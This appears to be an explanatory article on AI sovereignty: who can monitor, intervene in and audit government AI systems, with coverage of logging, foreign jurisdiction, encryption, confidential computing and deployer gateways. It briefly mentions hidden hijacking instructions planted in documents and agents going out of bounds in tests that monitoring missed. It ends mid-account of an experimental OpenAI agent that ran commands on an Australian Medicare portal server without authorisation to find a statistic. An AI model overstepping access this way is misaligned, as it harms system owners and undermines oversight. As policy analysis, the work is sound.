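# Data and infrastructure sovereignty in national AI deployment: who can monitor, intervene in and audit AI systems

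## Who holds power over an AI system that a government uses

AI sovereignty is a state's capacity to make and carry out its own decisions about the AI systems it uses. It has drawn attention because governments now use large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to write answers to questions, in ordinary administration. Few states train the best of these models themselves. Most rent both the model and the machines that run it, often from American companies, so a ministry's daily work depends on firms that answer to another country's law. The ministry's control over its own system depends on whether it can monitor the system, whether it can change or stop it, and whether anyone can later find out what the system did.

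Several organisations usually share the work of building and running an AI system that a government uses. A *developer* trains the model and holds its *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. An *operator* runs the machines that the model runs on, and is often a cloud company, which rents out computing power over the internet. A *deployer* is the public body that uses the model for its own task. A *supplier* is any outside company that the deployer relies on. One organisation can have more than one role. A developer that sells access to a model on its own machines is also the operator, and a ministry that downloads a model with published weights and runs it in its own building is both operator and deployer.

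### The path of a request

Britain publishes unusually detailed descriptions of the AI tools its departments use. *DBT: Redbox*, from the Department for Business and Trade, describes an assistant that about 200 of the department's staff were trying out in February 2025. Suppose a staff member uploads a set of briefings and asks for a summary of another country's position on tariffs. The application, which the department maintains with some help from contractors, splits the briefings into passages. A small Amazon model turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that the software can find the passages closest to the question. The application then sends those passages and the question to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the American company Anthropic.

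The model runs on Bedrock, a service through which the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several developers, rather than on the department's own machines or Anthropic's. The answer cites the briefings, and the official decides what to do with it. The department keeps a copy of the exchange in its own data store, where staff can read it only with permission and a valid reason. The tool has since changed its name. Dennen and Chernbumroong explain in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (2026) that the department had moved far from the code it first took from a central government team, and that this team retired the original in December 2025.

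A citizen's question to GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers from official guidance, leaves a fuller record. According to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, the software first rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. It writes an accepted question to an encrypted database, searches an index of roughly 100,000 government pages, and passes the relevant extracts to a Claude model on Bedrock, which drafts an answer. A language model then checks the draft before the citizen sees it. The question, the answer and the details of each model response stay in the database for 12 months, and the system logs every staff visit to the administration screens. These records form an *audit trail*, a stored record that lets someone reconstruct a system's past behaviour.

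The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* describes all three roles. The extracts go to a model that Anthropic trained and that runs on AWS's machines, in accounts that the Government Digital Service controls. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the service reaches Anthropic's models through an existing agreement with AWS. Anthropic gave the team engineering advice, but the government gets the model from AWS, the operator.

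The operator can produce a record too. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log that records the time of each call, the model, the caller's identity, and the text of the request and the reply. The log is stored in the customer's own account. Logging is off by default and does not cover calls through every entry point to Bedrock. The "caller" is whichever identity the AWS account recognises, so if an application makes all its calls under one identity, the log will show that the application made a request, but only the deployer's own records can link that request to a particular official.

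The developer ordinarily gets no record of how its system is used. AWS, for example, copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS controls. AWS's *Data protection* states that developers therefore cannot access Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers.

None of this guarantees that a usable record exists. A sister tool, also called Redbox and also on AWS, served about 2,000 civil servants in the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in early 2025. It kept what they typed for 30 days, but *DSIT - Redbox*, which the science department published on 28 April 2025, describes that data as "not accessible, even to administrators". The same day, *UK Government use of AI* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, noted a *New Scientist* report that departments said they retained no record of prompts. The firm's data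 protection specialist, Jon Baines, found it surprising that the government could not retrieve them. Keeping data that nobody can open is technically different from keeping none, but it leaves an outside examiner in much the same position.

More is at stake when the model can act as well as answer, for instance by sending a message or changing a file. A transcript is then not enough, because an examiner also needs to know what the system did and under whose authority.

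### Monitoring, intervention and audit

*Monitoring* means observing a system's inputs, outputs and actions while it is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, uses the term more broadly for any type of measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. This includes checks that the system still works as intended and checks on its effects on people. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of power because it concerns only who can see what the system is doing.

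*Intervention* means changing, restricting or stopping a system in use. It ranges from rewording the instructions that an application sends with each question to closing the account.

An *audit* is an examination of a system and its records, after the fact or at intervals, by someone entitled to carry it out. The entitlement matters because much of the information an auditor needs is confidential. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. These audits would cover the whole developer, including its staff, its security and the models it uses internally. A national audit office examining a ministry's chatbot would instead start with the records of the deployer and the operator. The findings of both kinds of audit go out of date. Brundage and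 colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may mislead within days or weeks as models, software and users change, and they want continuous automated monitoring alongside periodic audits.

Each of these powers can exist without the other two, and a government may hold different powers over different parts of a system. For example, the government team behind GOV.UK Chat can switch off its chatbot, but it does not train the underlying model. Its power over the model is mostly limited to monitoring. It watches for updates that might affect the service and can notice when answers change, but it cannot alter the weights or inspect the developer's internal records.

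Anthropic's position on Bedrock is nearly the reverse. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to its recent Fable models, so a customer must let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and possibly read them. If the customer's settings forbid this, the request fails, unless the customer has qualified for an exemption. Anthropic receives none of the content, but it can still restrict a ministry's use of its model. This division of roles can change. When the first Fable model appeared on Bedrock in June 2026, the security firm Securosis reported that customers could use it only by agreeing to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. AWS has since taken over the review. The older sharing setting still unlocks the Fable models and lets AWS keep and read the content, but none of it now goes to Anthropic.

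An outside examiner can usually only audit an AI system. An auditor with a right to the files can establish in March what the system told citizens in January, but may have no live view of it and no authority to turn it off. The right to the files is also of little use if they are missing, as the Redbox case suggests.

### Legal and operational sovereignty

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, starts from the classical definition of sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces how that idea shifted from the absolute monarchies of the sixteenth century to the popular sovereignty of the eighteenth. Applied to AI, the word usually describes a capacity rather than a status. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a state's capacity to act deliberately and decide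 independently about how it develops, deploys and governs AI systems.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal from operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty concerns ownership, compliance and *jurisdiction*, the power of a state to give binding orders to a person or company. Operational sovereignty is the ability to observe the state of a system, decide on the basis of local conditions, check the decision and carry it out. Cruzes works for Ciena, which makes network equipment, though he writes in a personal capacity, and he emphasises power supply, cooling and optical cables. The distinction does not depend on that emphasis. A ministry may own every document it feeds into a model and have an excellent contract, but if it never switched on the logs and employs nobody who could move the service to another model, its sovereignty is mostly legal. The opposite also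 happens when local staff run a system competently but a foreign court can give orders to the company that owns it.

Most scholars of the subject treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, mainly because an AI system has many layers (energy, chips, data centres, data, models, applications) and hardly any state controls them all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives India as an example of "partial sovereignty" because it builds its own language models and public computing facilities but relies heavily on American chips and cloud services. Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue in *Sovereign AI* that a state can lose control of a model over time through updates and links to outside services, so it has to maintain its ability to examine and adapt its models.

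Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, also put the continuum into mathematics. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), computing power (C), control over models (M) and fit with local norms (N), and define sovereignty as a weighted sum:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N, where the weights add up to 1.

Money buys a higher score on each, with diminishing returns. Control over models gets an extra term, θDC, in which θ measures how strongly data and computing power reinforce each other; if a country lacks either one, the term vanishes and spending on models achieves less. A separate variable, O, stands for openness to foreign technology and research, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full integration. Its benefit is g ln(1 + kO), which flattens out as openness grows, and its cost in exposure is pO, which does not. If α is the weight a government gives to sovereignty and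 λ its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness works out as

O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k,

so long as the result lies between 0 and 1. A government that cares more about sovereignty, or fears exposure more, should be less open, but total isolation is right only when the first term is no larger than the second.

This states the trade-off neatly but is not evidence for it, because assuming a benefit that levels off and a cost that does not will tend to produce a compromise. A more serious weakness here is that the weighted sum lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another, although monitoring, intervention and audit do not substitute for each other in that way. A country with excellent data centres could rate well while having no means of stopping the model that runs in them.

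### Is the term too vague to use?

Some researchers doubt that "AI sovereignty" can guide policy. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) says that defining it is "like trying to nail jelly to a wall". The "harder" meaning requires every component to be domestic, which most countries cannot afford. The "softer" meaning requires only some strategic control over one's dependencies, and may give false comfort while vendors keep the leverage. Huynh's *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (2026) finds that the European Union uses the word for limits on foreign cloud providers, while Malaysia uses it for a policy of hosting American and Chinese providers side by side. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, quoted in consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, told governments in February 2026 that they could have sovereign AI now by adopting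 the best of American technology while their own companies caught up. New America's *Re-Coding Agency* (2025) calls much of what passes for sovereignty "political theater".

The critics are right that the word "sovereignty" cannot settle a procurement decision when it covers both excluding American suppliers and buying from them. The objection has less force against the specific powers to monitor, intervene in and audit a system. There is a clear answer to whether a ministry can read last month's logs, even if there may be none to whether it is "sovereign". To remedy this vagueness, Stanford HAI similarly recommends that a government say why it wants to reduce a dependency and at which layer.

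### Why governments want these powers at home

Secrecy is the motive best documented in governments' own words. Britain's Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT. The science department presents Redbox as a way for officials to use such models on material up to "Official Sensitive", a marking for sensitive information below Secret. At the trade department, that material can include negotiating strategy. The evidence here for the other motives comes mostly from researchers who describe what governments worry about.

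One worry is continuity of service. Meinhardt and colleagues report fears of "kill switches", by which a supplier or its home state could cut off a system from abroad, and they find that defence and security bodies are the main buyers of clouds that work with no outside connection. Governments also want protection from foreign pressure, which the mere threat of a cutoff can be enough to exert. They fear foreign surveillance too. American export controls are another concern, having delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A state is also accountable to its own courts and citizens for what its systems do, so it needs records and explanations that it can put before them. Stanford HAI names France and Brazil among the countries that are building up regulatory oversight in the name of AI sovereignty.

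The Atlantic Council observes that each goal requires a different level of domestic capability and control. Goals can also conflict within a single system. The science department's Redbox made officials' conversations with it unreadable even to its administrators, which protected confidentiality but also kept the system's responses from anyone who might later need to review them.

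## Where the data sits and whose law reaches it

*Data residency* is a requirement or promise to store data, and sometimes to process it, in a given territory. Location alone does not protect data from foreign governments, because courts give orders to people and companies, and a company with its headquarters in Seattle can copy a file from a disk in Paris without sending anyone there. Some suppliers nevertheless present data residency as such protection. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the American chipmaker Nvidia sells "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, partly on the promise that work done inside a country is beyond the legal reach of foreign authorities. If Nvidia's customers do gain protection, it is mostly because domestic telecoms companies often run the machines.

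### Orders under American law

The United States enacted the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) in March 2018. Its central provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, covers companies that carry electronic communications or provide "remote computing", which includes renting out storage and processing power. A company that receives a valid order must hand over the contents of communications, and any other record about a customer, within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), which the law professor Peter Swire co-wrote, explains that this test replaces location in deciding whether the company must comply.

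"Control" is the word that matters most to a European government. A court may well find that an American parent company controls a file stored by its French subsidiary if the parent can tell the subsidiary to send the file, or can log in and fetch it, even if the parent has never touched the file. Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, says the act covers data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by non-American companies that have American customers.

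Richard, a senator reporting to the French Senate's law committee, notes that investigators using the act must first obtain a search warrant from an American judge, which requires reasonable grounds to think that the data contains evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. A ministry's negotiating files are therefore an unlikely target.

Intelligence agencies, which operate under a different law, are more likely to target them. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American authorities collect the data of foreigners abroad from American providers without a warrant for each person, and Richard says that this includes data on servers outside the United States. A special court approves the general rules of the programme, not the individual targets. The authorities can also require a provider to help with the collection, not just to hand over data it has already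 stored. A third instrument, Executive Order 12333, authorises American agencies to use their own technical means to gather intelligence, including in bulk, from places outside the United States, such as a data centre in Paris.

Other states have comparable powers. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to assist its intelligence services and covers those services' work abroad. A 2023 Indian law requires those who process personal data to give it to the state for purposes that include security and public order. European governments worry mainly about American law because they buy mostly from American companies.

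### The conflict with European law

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data can have legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which states help each other with criminal investigations. An American warrant served directly on a cloud company bypasses such agreements, so the company may have to choose between disobeying an American judge and breaking European law. The company can cite Article 48 in the American court, which can weigh the other state's interests, but the article cannot cancel the order.

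The article is also limited to personal data, and many government secrets are not about identifiable people. The EU's Data Act of 2023 requires cloud companies to take technical, legal and organisational measures against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the Union, such as a draft position on tariffs.

Whether personal data may be sent to the United States is a separate question. The GDPR allows transfers to countries whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such findings for the United States, in 2015 and 2020. In 2020 it held that American intelligence agencies' data collection was disproportionate and that Europeans had too few ways to challenge it in court. The Commission adopted a replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. American companies certify themselves under it, as Microsoft,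 Google and Amazon have done. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French National Assembly, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, but the court dismissed his case in September 2025. Certified companies could therefore still lawfully receive European personal data when Richard reported that December. The framework permits these transfers but does not stop an American authority from demanding the data afterwards, and it does not apply to the draft on tariffs.

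### What suppliers will and will not promise

In 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement examined contracts including the one for the national health data platform, which had run on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2019. On 10 June senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. According to the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, he replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it." ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes another statement from the hearing, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

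PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* said Microsoft's testimony contradicted years of security assurances. The CLOUD Act had allowed such access for seven years, but the testimony mattered politically because a supplier had now acknowledged it on oath to the parliament of a country whose national health data platform it hosted. The Senate inquiry found that Azure was supposed to host the platform for only two years, and that nobody had carried out the plan to leave. The Connexion's *France moves to cut reliance on Microsoft for health data* reports that the French government has launched a programme to reduce the health service's reliance on Microsoft.

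Suppliers have since promised more. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) is the transcript of a sworn hearing on 13 May 2026, at which Latombe chaired the questioning of Microsoft, Google and AWS. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that the company now commits by contract to challenge every CLOUD Act or FISA request in court. She said it had never disclosed data from a European public administration and had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. Microsoft had also finished its "EU Data Boundary", a programme for keeping customers' data in the EU and its close trading partners. AWS had opened a separate European cloud in January, with European staff and its own copy of the source code.

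Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked what would happen once a judge had upheld an order and no appeal remained. De Bilbao went back to the safeguards and offered to answer in writing. Arnaud David of AWS said the case had never arisen. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said his company obeys judges in every country where it operates. Chatelain thanked him for admitting it and took the other answers to mean that their companies would comply too.

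She was probably right. Going to court can defeat or narrow an order, and de Bilbao said that Microsoft had won a federal case over a FISA order, but a promise to go to court cannot guarantee the result. Meinhardt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Microsoft and AWS, which offer to compensate customers if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. They read the offer as an implicit admission that the companies remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

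De Bilbao fairly points out that the EU adopted rules in 2023 allowing one member state's authorities to order a cloud company to produce evidence wherever the data is stored, so Europe accepts such orders when they come from its own judges.

The record of few disclosures is reassuring but hard for a customer to check. Google said that American law lets it publish FISA requests only in broad bands, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff have no more exact figures. AWS said that its figures include secret requests, and that none had led it to give the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Latombe doubted that anyone could publish exact counts of requests that the law keeps secret. Cigref, an association of large French organisations that use digital services, had already told the same Assemblée nationale inquiry that access under FISA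 can be both legal and secret. A government that relies on the published record trusts the supplier and assumes that American policy towards it will not change.

### Prompts, replies and logs

An AI system creates more data for a government to protect. When a trade department's AI assistant handles a briefing on tariffs, parts of the briefing end up in the search index, the prompt, the reply and perhaps a log. Each copy can have a different location, holder and deletion date. A log on a foreign company's machines exposes the briefing as much as storing the briefing there would, and sometimes more, because the log may include a summary that picks out the most important points.

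*Telemetry*, the technical and usage data that a running service sends back to its supplier, can be revealing even when it contains no text. It may show which department used which model, when, and how heavily. A burst of late-night activity at a trade ministry would interest another country's negotiators even without the text. The CLOUD Act's wording, any record "pertaining to a customer", is broad enough to include this data.

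A residency promise therefore means little until the buyer knows which copies it covers. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, written for public bodies that buy cloud services, covers some of what buyers should check. Besides where data is stored, its criteria include whether a non-EU authority could compel access to data or systems through legal, contractual or technical channels. They also include whether customers can see when, where and by whom their data is accessed, including how an AI model has used it, and whether the customer or an EU authority can oversee logs and alerts directly.

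Here too, the data's location may not determine who has access to it. The Bedrock log of prompts and replies is stored in the customer's own account, but on AWS's machines. The human review that Anthropic requires for its Fable models usually leaves AWS, an American company, with a readable copy of the prompts and replies. AWS argued to the French deputies that it cannot hand over what it has no technical means of reading, but that argument would not apply to this copy.

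The surest way to keep logs from a foreign court is for the supplier not to hold any. The deployer can keep the only copy on machines subject to its own country's law, so that auditors can still examine it. Since 2024, French law has required state bodies to protect "particularly sensitive" data in commercial clouds from unauthorised access by foreign states. This category includes legally protected secrets and data needed for the state's essential tasks, if a breach could harm public order, health, safety or intellectual property. A prompt that quotes a document containing such data should qualify too, but an official who classifies the document may not think to classify the log that contains the prompt.

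### Keys that only the customer holds

Suppliers also offer a technical answer, which is to encrypt data so that they have nothing readable to hand over. Encrypted data can't be read without a key. The large cloud companies encrypt stored data by default, but a company that also holds the key can decrypt the data when a court orders it to.

The customer can instead hold the master key. In the usual design, the cloud service encrypts each file with a key and then encrypts that key with the master key. The master key stays in a secure device that the customer controls, or that a third party such as the French defence company Thales runs for it. To open a file, the service needs the device to decrypt the file's key. If the customer refuses to allow this, the cloud company has only scrambled data to give to a court. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Microsoft lets customers keep their keys outside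 its cloud and withdraw access at any time. However, customers who lose the key also lose their data, as Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, told the deputies.

Chatelain asked what proportion of customers do this, and neither Limantour nor Julien Lépine of AWS knew. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, does not regard encryption as sufficient protection against foreign law, partly because most customers also keep their keys in the cloud. A ministry could avoid that weakness by keeping its keys elsewhere.

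A language model turns the words of a prompt into numbers and calculates with them, which an ordinary model cannot do with encrypted text. The customer's device therefore has to release the key so that the service can decrypt the briefing, and both the briefing and the reply are readable in the machine's memory while the model works. *Homomorphic encryption* allows calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Lépine told the Assemblée nationale that AWS has no widely available version of it.

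Customer-held keys protect a ministry's archive much better than its conversations with a model. While the model is running, the ministry must trust the operator not to copy the memory, change the software to make copies, or log the text elsewhere. Withdrawing the key afterwards will not retrieve anything that has already leaked. This weakness matters more for intelligence collection than for a criminal warrant, because a warrant usually covers existing records, whereas section 702 can require continuing help.

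### Sealed hardware and proof of what runs in it

*Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that never leaves the chip. The data is readable only inside the processor, so neither the operator's staff nor the software that manages the rest of the machine should be able to read it. Large models mostly run on graphics processors, so these and the connection between the chips need the same protection.

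A ministry sending data over the network still has to know that the data is going into such an area, and that the program inside is the one it expects. *Remote attestation* is meant to prove this. When the protected area starts up, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software in it, which would change if even one character of the software changed. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends it to the ministry. The ministry's key service checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If both checks succeed, the service sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The model can then read the prompt, and the software encrypts the reply before it leaves. Limantour described the same safeguard from the operator's side, saying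 that the system blocks if the software or the chip's built-in code is not the expected version.

This removes much of the need to trust the operator's staff, but the customer must trust the chip's designer, which for advanced AI chips is usually American. A flaw in the chip, or a stolen signing key, would undermine every guarantee that depends on the chip. Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. An approved program that writes each prompt to an ordinary log outside the protected area would still pass the check. Someone the ministry trusts therefore has to read the source code of each version and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint.

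AWS's Nitro, a hardware system that runs under its cloud servers by default, is based on a related idea. David and Lépine said AWS's operators have no way to reach customers' data through it. If the design works as they describe, nobody at AWS could carry out an order for the contents of a running machine. But a general assurance from the company that designed the system is weaker evidence than a check by the customer's own key service each time it releases a key. Latombe asked AWS for a detailed written explanation.

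### Data in Paris, software from the United States

A ministry can keep its data in Paris on machines run by a French company, while an American company writes and regularly updates the software. S3NS, which Thales controls, has a similar arrangement, running Google's cloud software in France. Google told the Assemblée nationale that its AI services would join the S3NS catalogue before the end of 2026.

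An American order requiring Google to hand over files stored with S3NS would have a weak legal basis, because it would be hard to argue that Google possesses or controls them. Google has a 5 per cent stake in S3NS and a non-voting observer's seat, and says it has no access to the running system. In December 2025 S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, ANSSI's security qualification, which requires the operator to have its head office in the EU and caps non-European shareholders at 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. Some legal risk remains if S3NS has American customers or an American branch, because an order could then go to it directly. Even so, the data is much better protected from American orders than it would be in an American company's data centre in France.

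Updates are the weak point because they are new code that runs where the data is readable. A malicious update could copy prompts and send them out, so the French operator needs a way to stop it. At S3NS, according to Geraud de Lescazes, Google leaves each update on a secure server used as a quarantine zone. Thales, which has access to the source code, examines the update and alone decides whether to install it. Google says it does not know what happens after delivery. If that is accurate, Google also receives no telemetry.

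This safeguard depends on examining updates well, and the examiners have little time. Geraud de Lescazes said that updates arrive continuously and that every new service adds more. Many of them repair security flaws, which stay open while the repair is inspected. Chatelain said that ANSSI puts the average time before attackers exploit an unrepaired flaw at five days, and that other specialists had told the inquiry 24 hours. Limantour said that a system has several layers of defence, and that the risk from going without updates would take half-years to become serious. He was talking about the whole system and Chatelain about a single flaw, so both may be right. But an operator facing an urgent repair has to plan for the shorter time, and a day or so is hardly enough to study a large change to somebody else's code.

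Confidential computing would make this dilemma more visible but would not remove it. Every update changes the software's fingerprint, so the ministry's key service would not release the key until someone approved the new version. The decision stays in France if Thales or a French agency reads the code and approves it. If the ministry saves time by accepting whatever the American company has signed, it is trusting that company again, wherever the machines are.

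Bleu is a similar venture in which Orange and Capgemini use Microsoft's technology. The Senate inquiry accepted that its operator could be immune to American law, but still rejected this kind of cloud, objecting that France would remain dependent on the technology and that the American supplier could cut off access to it.

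## Monitoring: who can see what the system does

Even if a ministry keeps all its files beyond the reach of foreign courts, it may not know what its AI system is doing. Several organisations can watch the system as it runs, and each sees different things. These differences matter most for an *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web, opening files and running commands.

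| Who is watching | What it can see for itself | What it learns only from others |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that runs its own model | Prompts, replies, automated misuse flags, patterns across customers, changes to the model | What a reply led to in the customer's work |
| A cloud operator that runs another company's model | Traffic on its machines, as far as contracts and design allow | How the developer trained or changed the model |
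| The deployer | Its own prompts and replies, who sent them, the effects in its own systems | Other customers' problems, changes inside the model |
| A regulator | Very little while the system is running | Whatever companies and public bodies report or hand over |
| The owner of a website that an agent visits | Requests arriving at its server | That an AI sent them, and on whose behalf |

The developer can see patterns across many customers. If forty customers receive documents with the same hidden instruction meant to hijack the model, each customer sees at most one odd exchange, while the developer can see all forty. The deployer, however, has more context for judging each output. A benefits agency can discover that a claimant lost his payment because a fluent letter gave him the wrong deadline, but the developer would see only the letter.

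Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, uses this difference to build a theory of who should decide. Developers often see a model's dangers first, so Wang accepts that they should limit what their models can do. But they seldom know the local rules, the contract or the approval chain behind a particular action, and they do not answer for the result, a position Wang calls "authority without consequence". He would therefore leave the decision on each action to the organisation that bears its consequences. He is recommending a control system he designed himself, so his argument calls for some caution, but his reading of official frameworks supports it. The American, Singaporean and Japanese texts put most of the responsibility on the organisation using the AI, and even the EU's AI Act, which he finds the most focused on developers, gives deployers their own duties to monitor systems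 and keep logs.

### How suppliers look for misuse

Suppliers usually start with classifiers, programs that score each prompt and reply for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to write malware. A high score can block the reply or send the exchange to a human reviewer, who may close the account or decide that the request had a legitimate purpose, such as research for a novel. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, because an attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. To find it, the supplier has to keep the exchanges for a while and review them together.

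Suppliers' retention terms therefore matter to a government. In 2025, when organisations connected their own software to the models of OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, OpenAI by default kept their prompts and replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It did not store content after answering for customers it had approved for "zero data retention". Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models from its own cloud, let approved customers opt out of human review. Anthropic's terms for its Fable models on Bedrock are stricter, because only exempted customers can avoid storage and possible review.

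Zero retention by the supplier leaves a ministry with fewer copies of its secrets to protect. The supplier can still score each exchange as it happens, but it cannot review last week's traffic when a new kind of attack is discovered. This makes the system less safe unless the ministry reviews past traffic itself.

A state learns what a supplier's monitoring finds only if the supplier passes it on. OpenAI's misuse monitoring had detected a Canadian user's account, but the decision to warn anyone was left to the company, which banned the account in June 2025 without telling the police. The police later identified the user as the attacker in a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it would refer the account to law enforcement if it discovered it today.

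Suppliers also miss problems in their own laboratories, even though customer privacy doesn't limit what they can read there. According to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*, automated detection missed cases of Anthropic's agents going out of bounds, and the company found them only by manually auditing more than 140,000 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the State of California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet tested that allegation.

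### The deployer's own gateway

A deployer can do its own monitoring by sending every request through a *gateway*, a program that runs on machines it controls, between its staff and the model. Suppose an official at a trade department asks for a summary of a briefing on tariffs. The gateway checks who the official is and whether they may use the model for this purpose. It searches the text for things that should not leave the department, such as passport numbers or a Secret marking, and removes them or refuses the request. It then records the request and forwards it to the supplier. The reply also passes through the gateway, which can check and record it. The gateway can also alert a duty officer when something looks wrong, such as one account sending 5,000 requests in a night.

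The arrangement works only if staff cannot bypass it. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes a design called Praxa that addresses this by keeping the supplier's credentials, the secret codes that identify a paying customer, in a separate component called the broker. The staff's applications and the model never hold these credentials, so an application that contacted the supplier directly could not identify itself.

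Praxa's gateway establishes the user, the purpose and the limits of the user's authority, and fixed rules then determine whether an action can go ahead. Praxa does not rely on the model, or on any text the model reads, to establish what the model is allowed to do. After an action, another component checks the outside system to see whether it had the intended effect. This check matters for agents because a log entry reading "file deleted" may record only that the model asked for the deletion, or that it reported success when the deletion had failed.

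A gateway's record also identifies the official who made each request, which the operator's log may not do. The department keeps its records when it changes supplier. Wang's system is also designed to make records portable. It organises them by action, recording whether the rules allow the action, when it begins, the assumptions behind it, who approves it and how it turns out. Cruzes recommends open standards for telemetry, which would make it easier to compare records from different suppliers.

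The gateway has drawbacks. It gathers a department's most sensitive questions in one place, so someone must decide who may read them, and the department needs a way to show later that nobody has altered the log. If the gateway breaks down, the AI service stops. A department that rents its gateway from a foreign cloud company also lets that company monitor AI use that the department wanted to monitor alone.

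### What a gateway misses

A gateway records the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. It cannot capture the calculations in between or the results of the developer's own tests. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the developer may withhold that text or supply only a summary.

The developer or operator can also change the system without telling the customer. It might replace the weights behind a familiar name, tighten a safety filter, or reword the hidden instructions that it adds to every request. A deployer can look for such changes by sending the same test questions every day and comparing the answers. The method needs a fair number of questions, because a model's answers vary by chance. If a model normally answers 90 per cent of 200 independent questions correctly, the standard error of one day's score is

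√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or about two percentage points. A fall to 88 per cent could easily be chance, while a fall to 82 per cent almost certainly is not. Even then the deployer knows only that something has changed, and has to ask the supplier what. A change that affects none of the test questions will escape notice altogether.

Some traffic never reaches the gateway. An official may paste a paragraph into a chatbot on a private phone, or an update to ordinary office software may add an AI assistant that connects directly to its maker's servers. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without their directors' knowledge, though they present this as their understanding rather than a measured figure. When an agent runs on the supplier's machines, only the task and the result pass through the gateway, even though the agent may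 have visited fifty websites in between.

Blycha and colleagues also point to a legal limit. A deployer's rules can restrict which resources an agent reaches, but they do not determine the authority under which it acts. A person reading the record may see that an agent accepted a contractor's price at 10.14 a.m. but not whether this bound the department to pay.

Finally, a gateway reveals nothing about agents that belong to somebody else, and in June 2026 one of these entered an Australian government system.

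### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

The agent belonged to OpenAI, and no Australian body had bought it, deployed it or asked it to do anything. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that was for internal use only and did not have all the safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of the company's later account. OpenAI sets its models research questions to teach them to find and interpret published information, and one of these asked how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

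The agent had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency that administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, uses this portal to publish statistics about the scheme.

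The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the portal's public page without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI says the agent did all this to find the spending figure.

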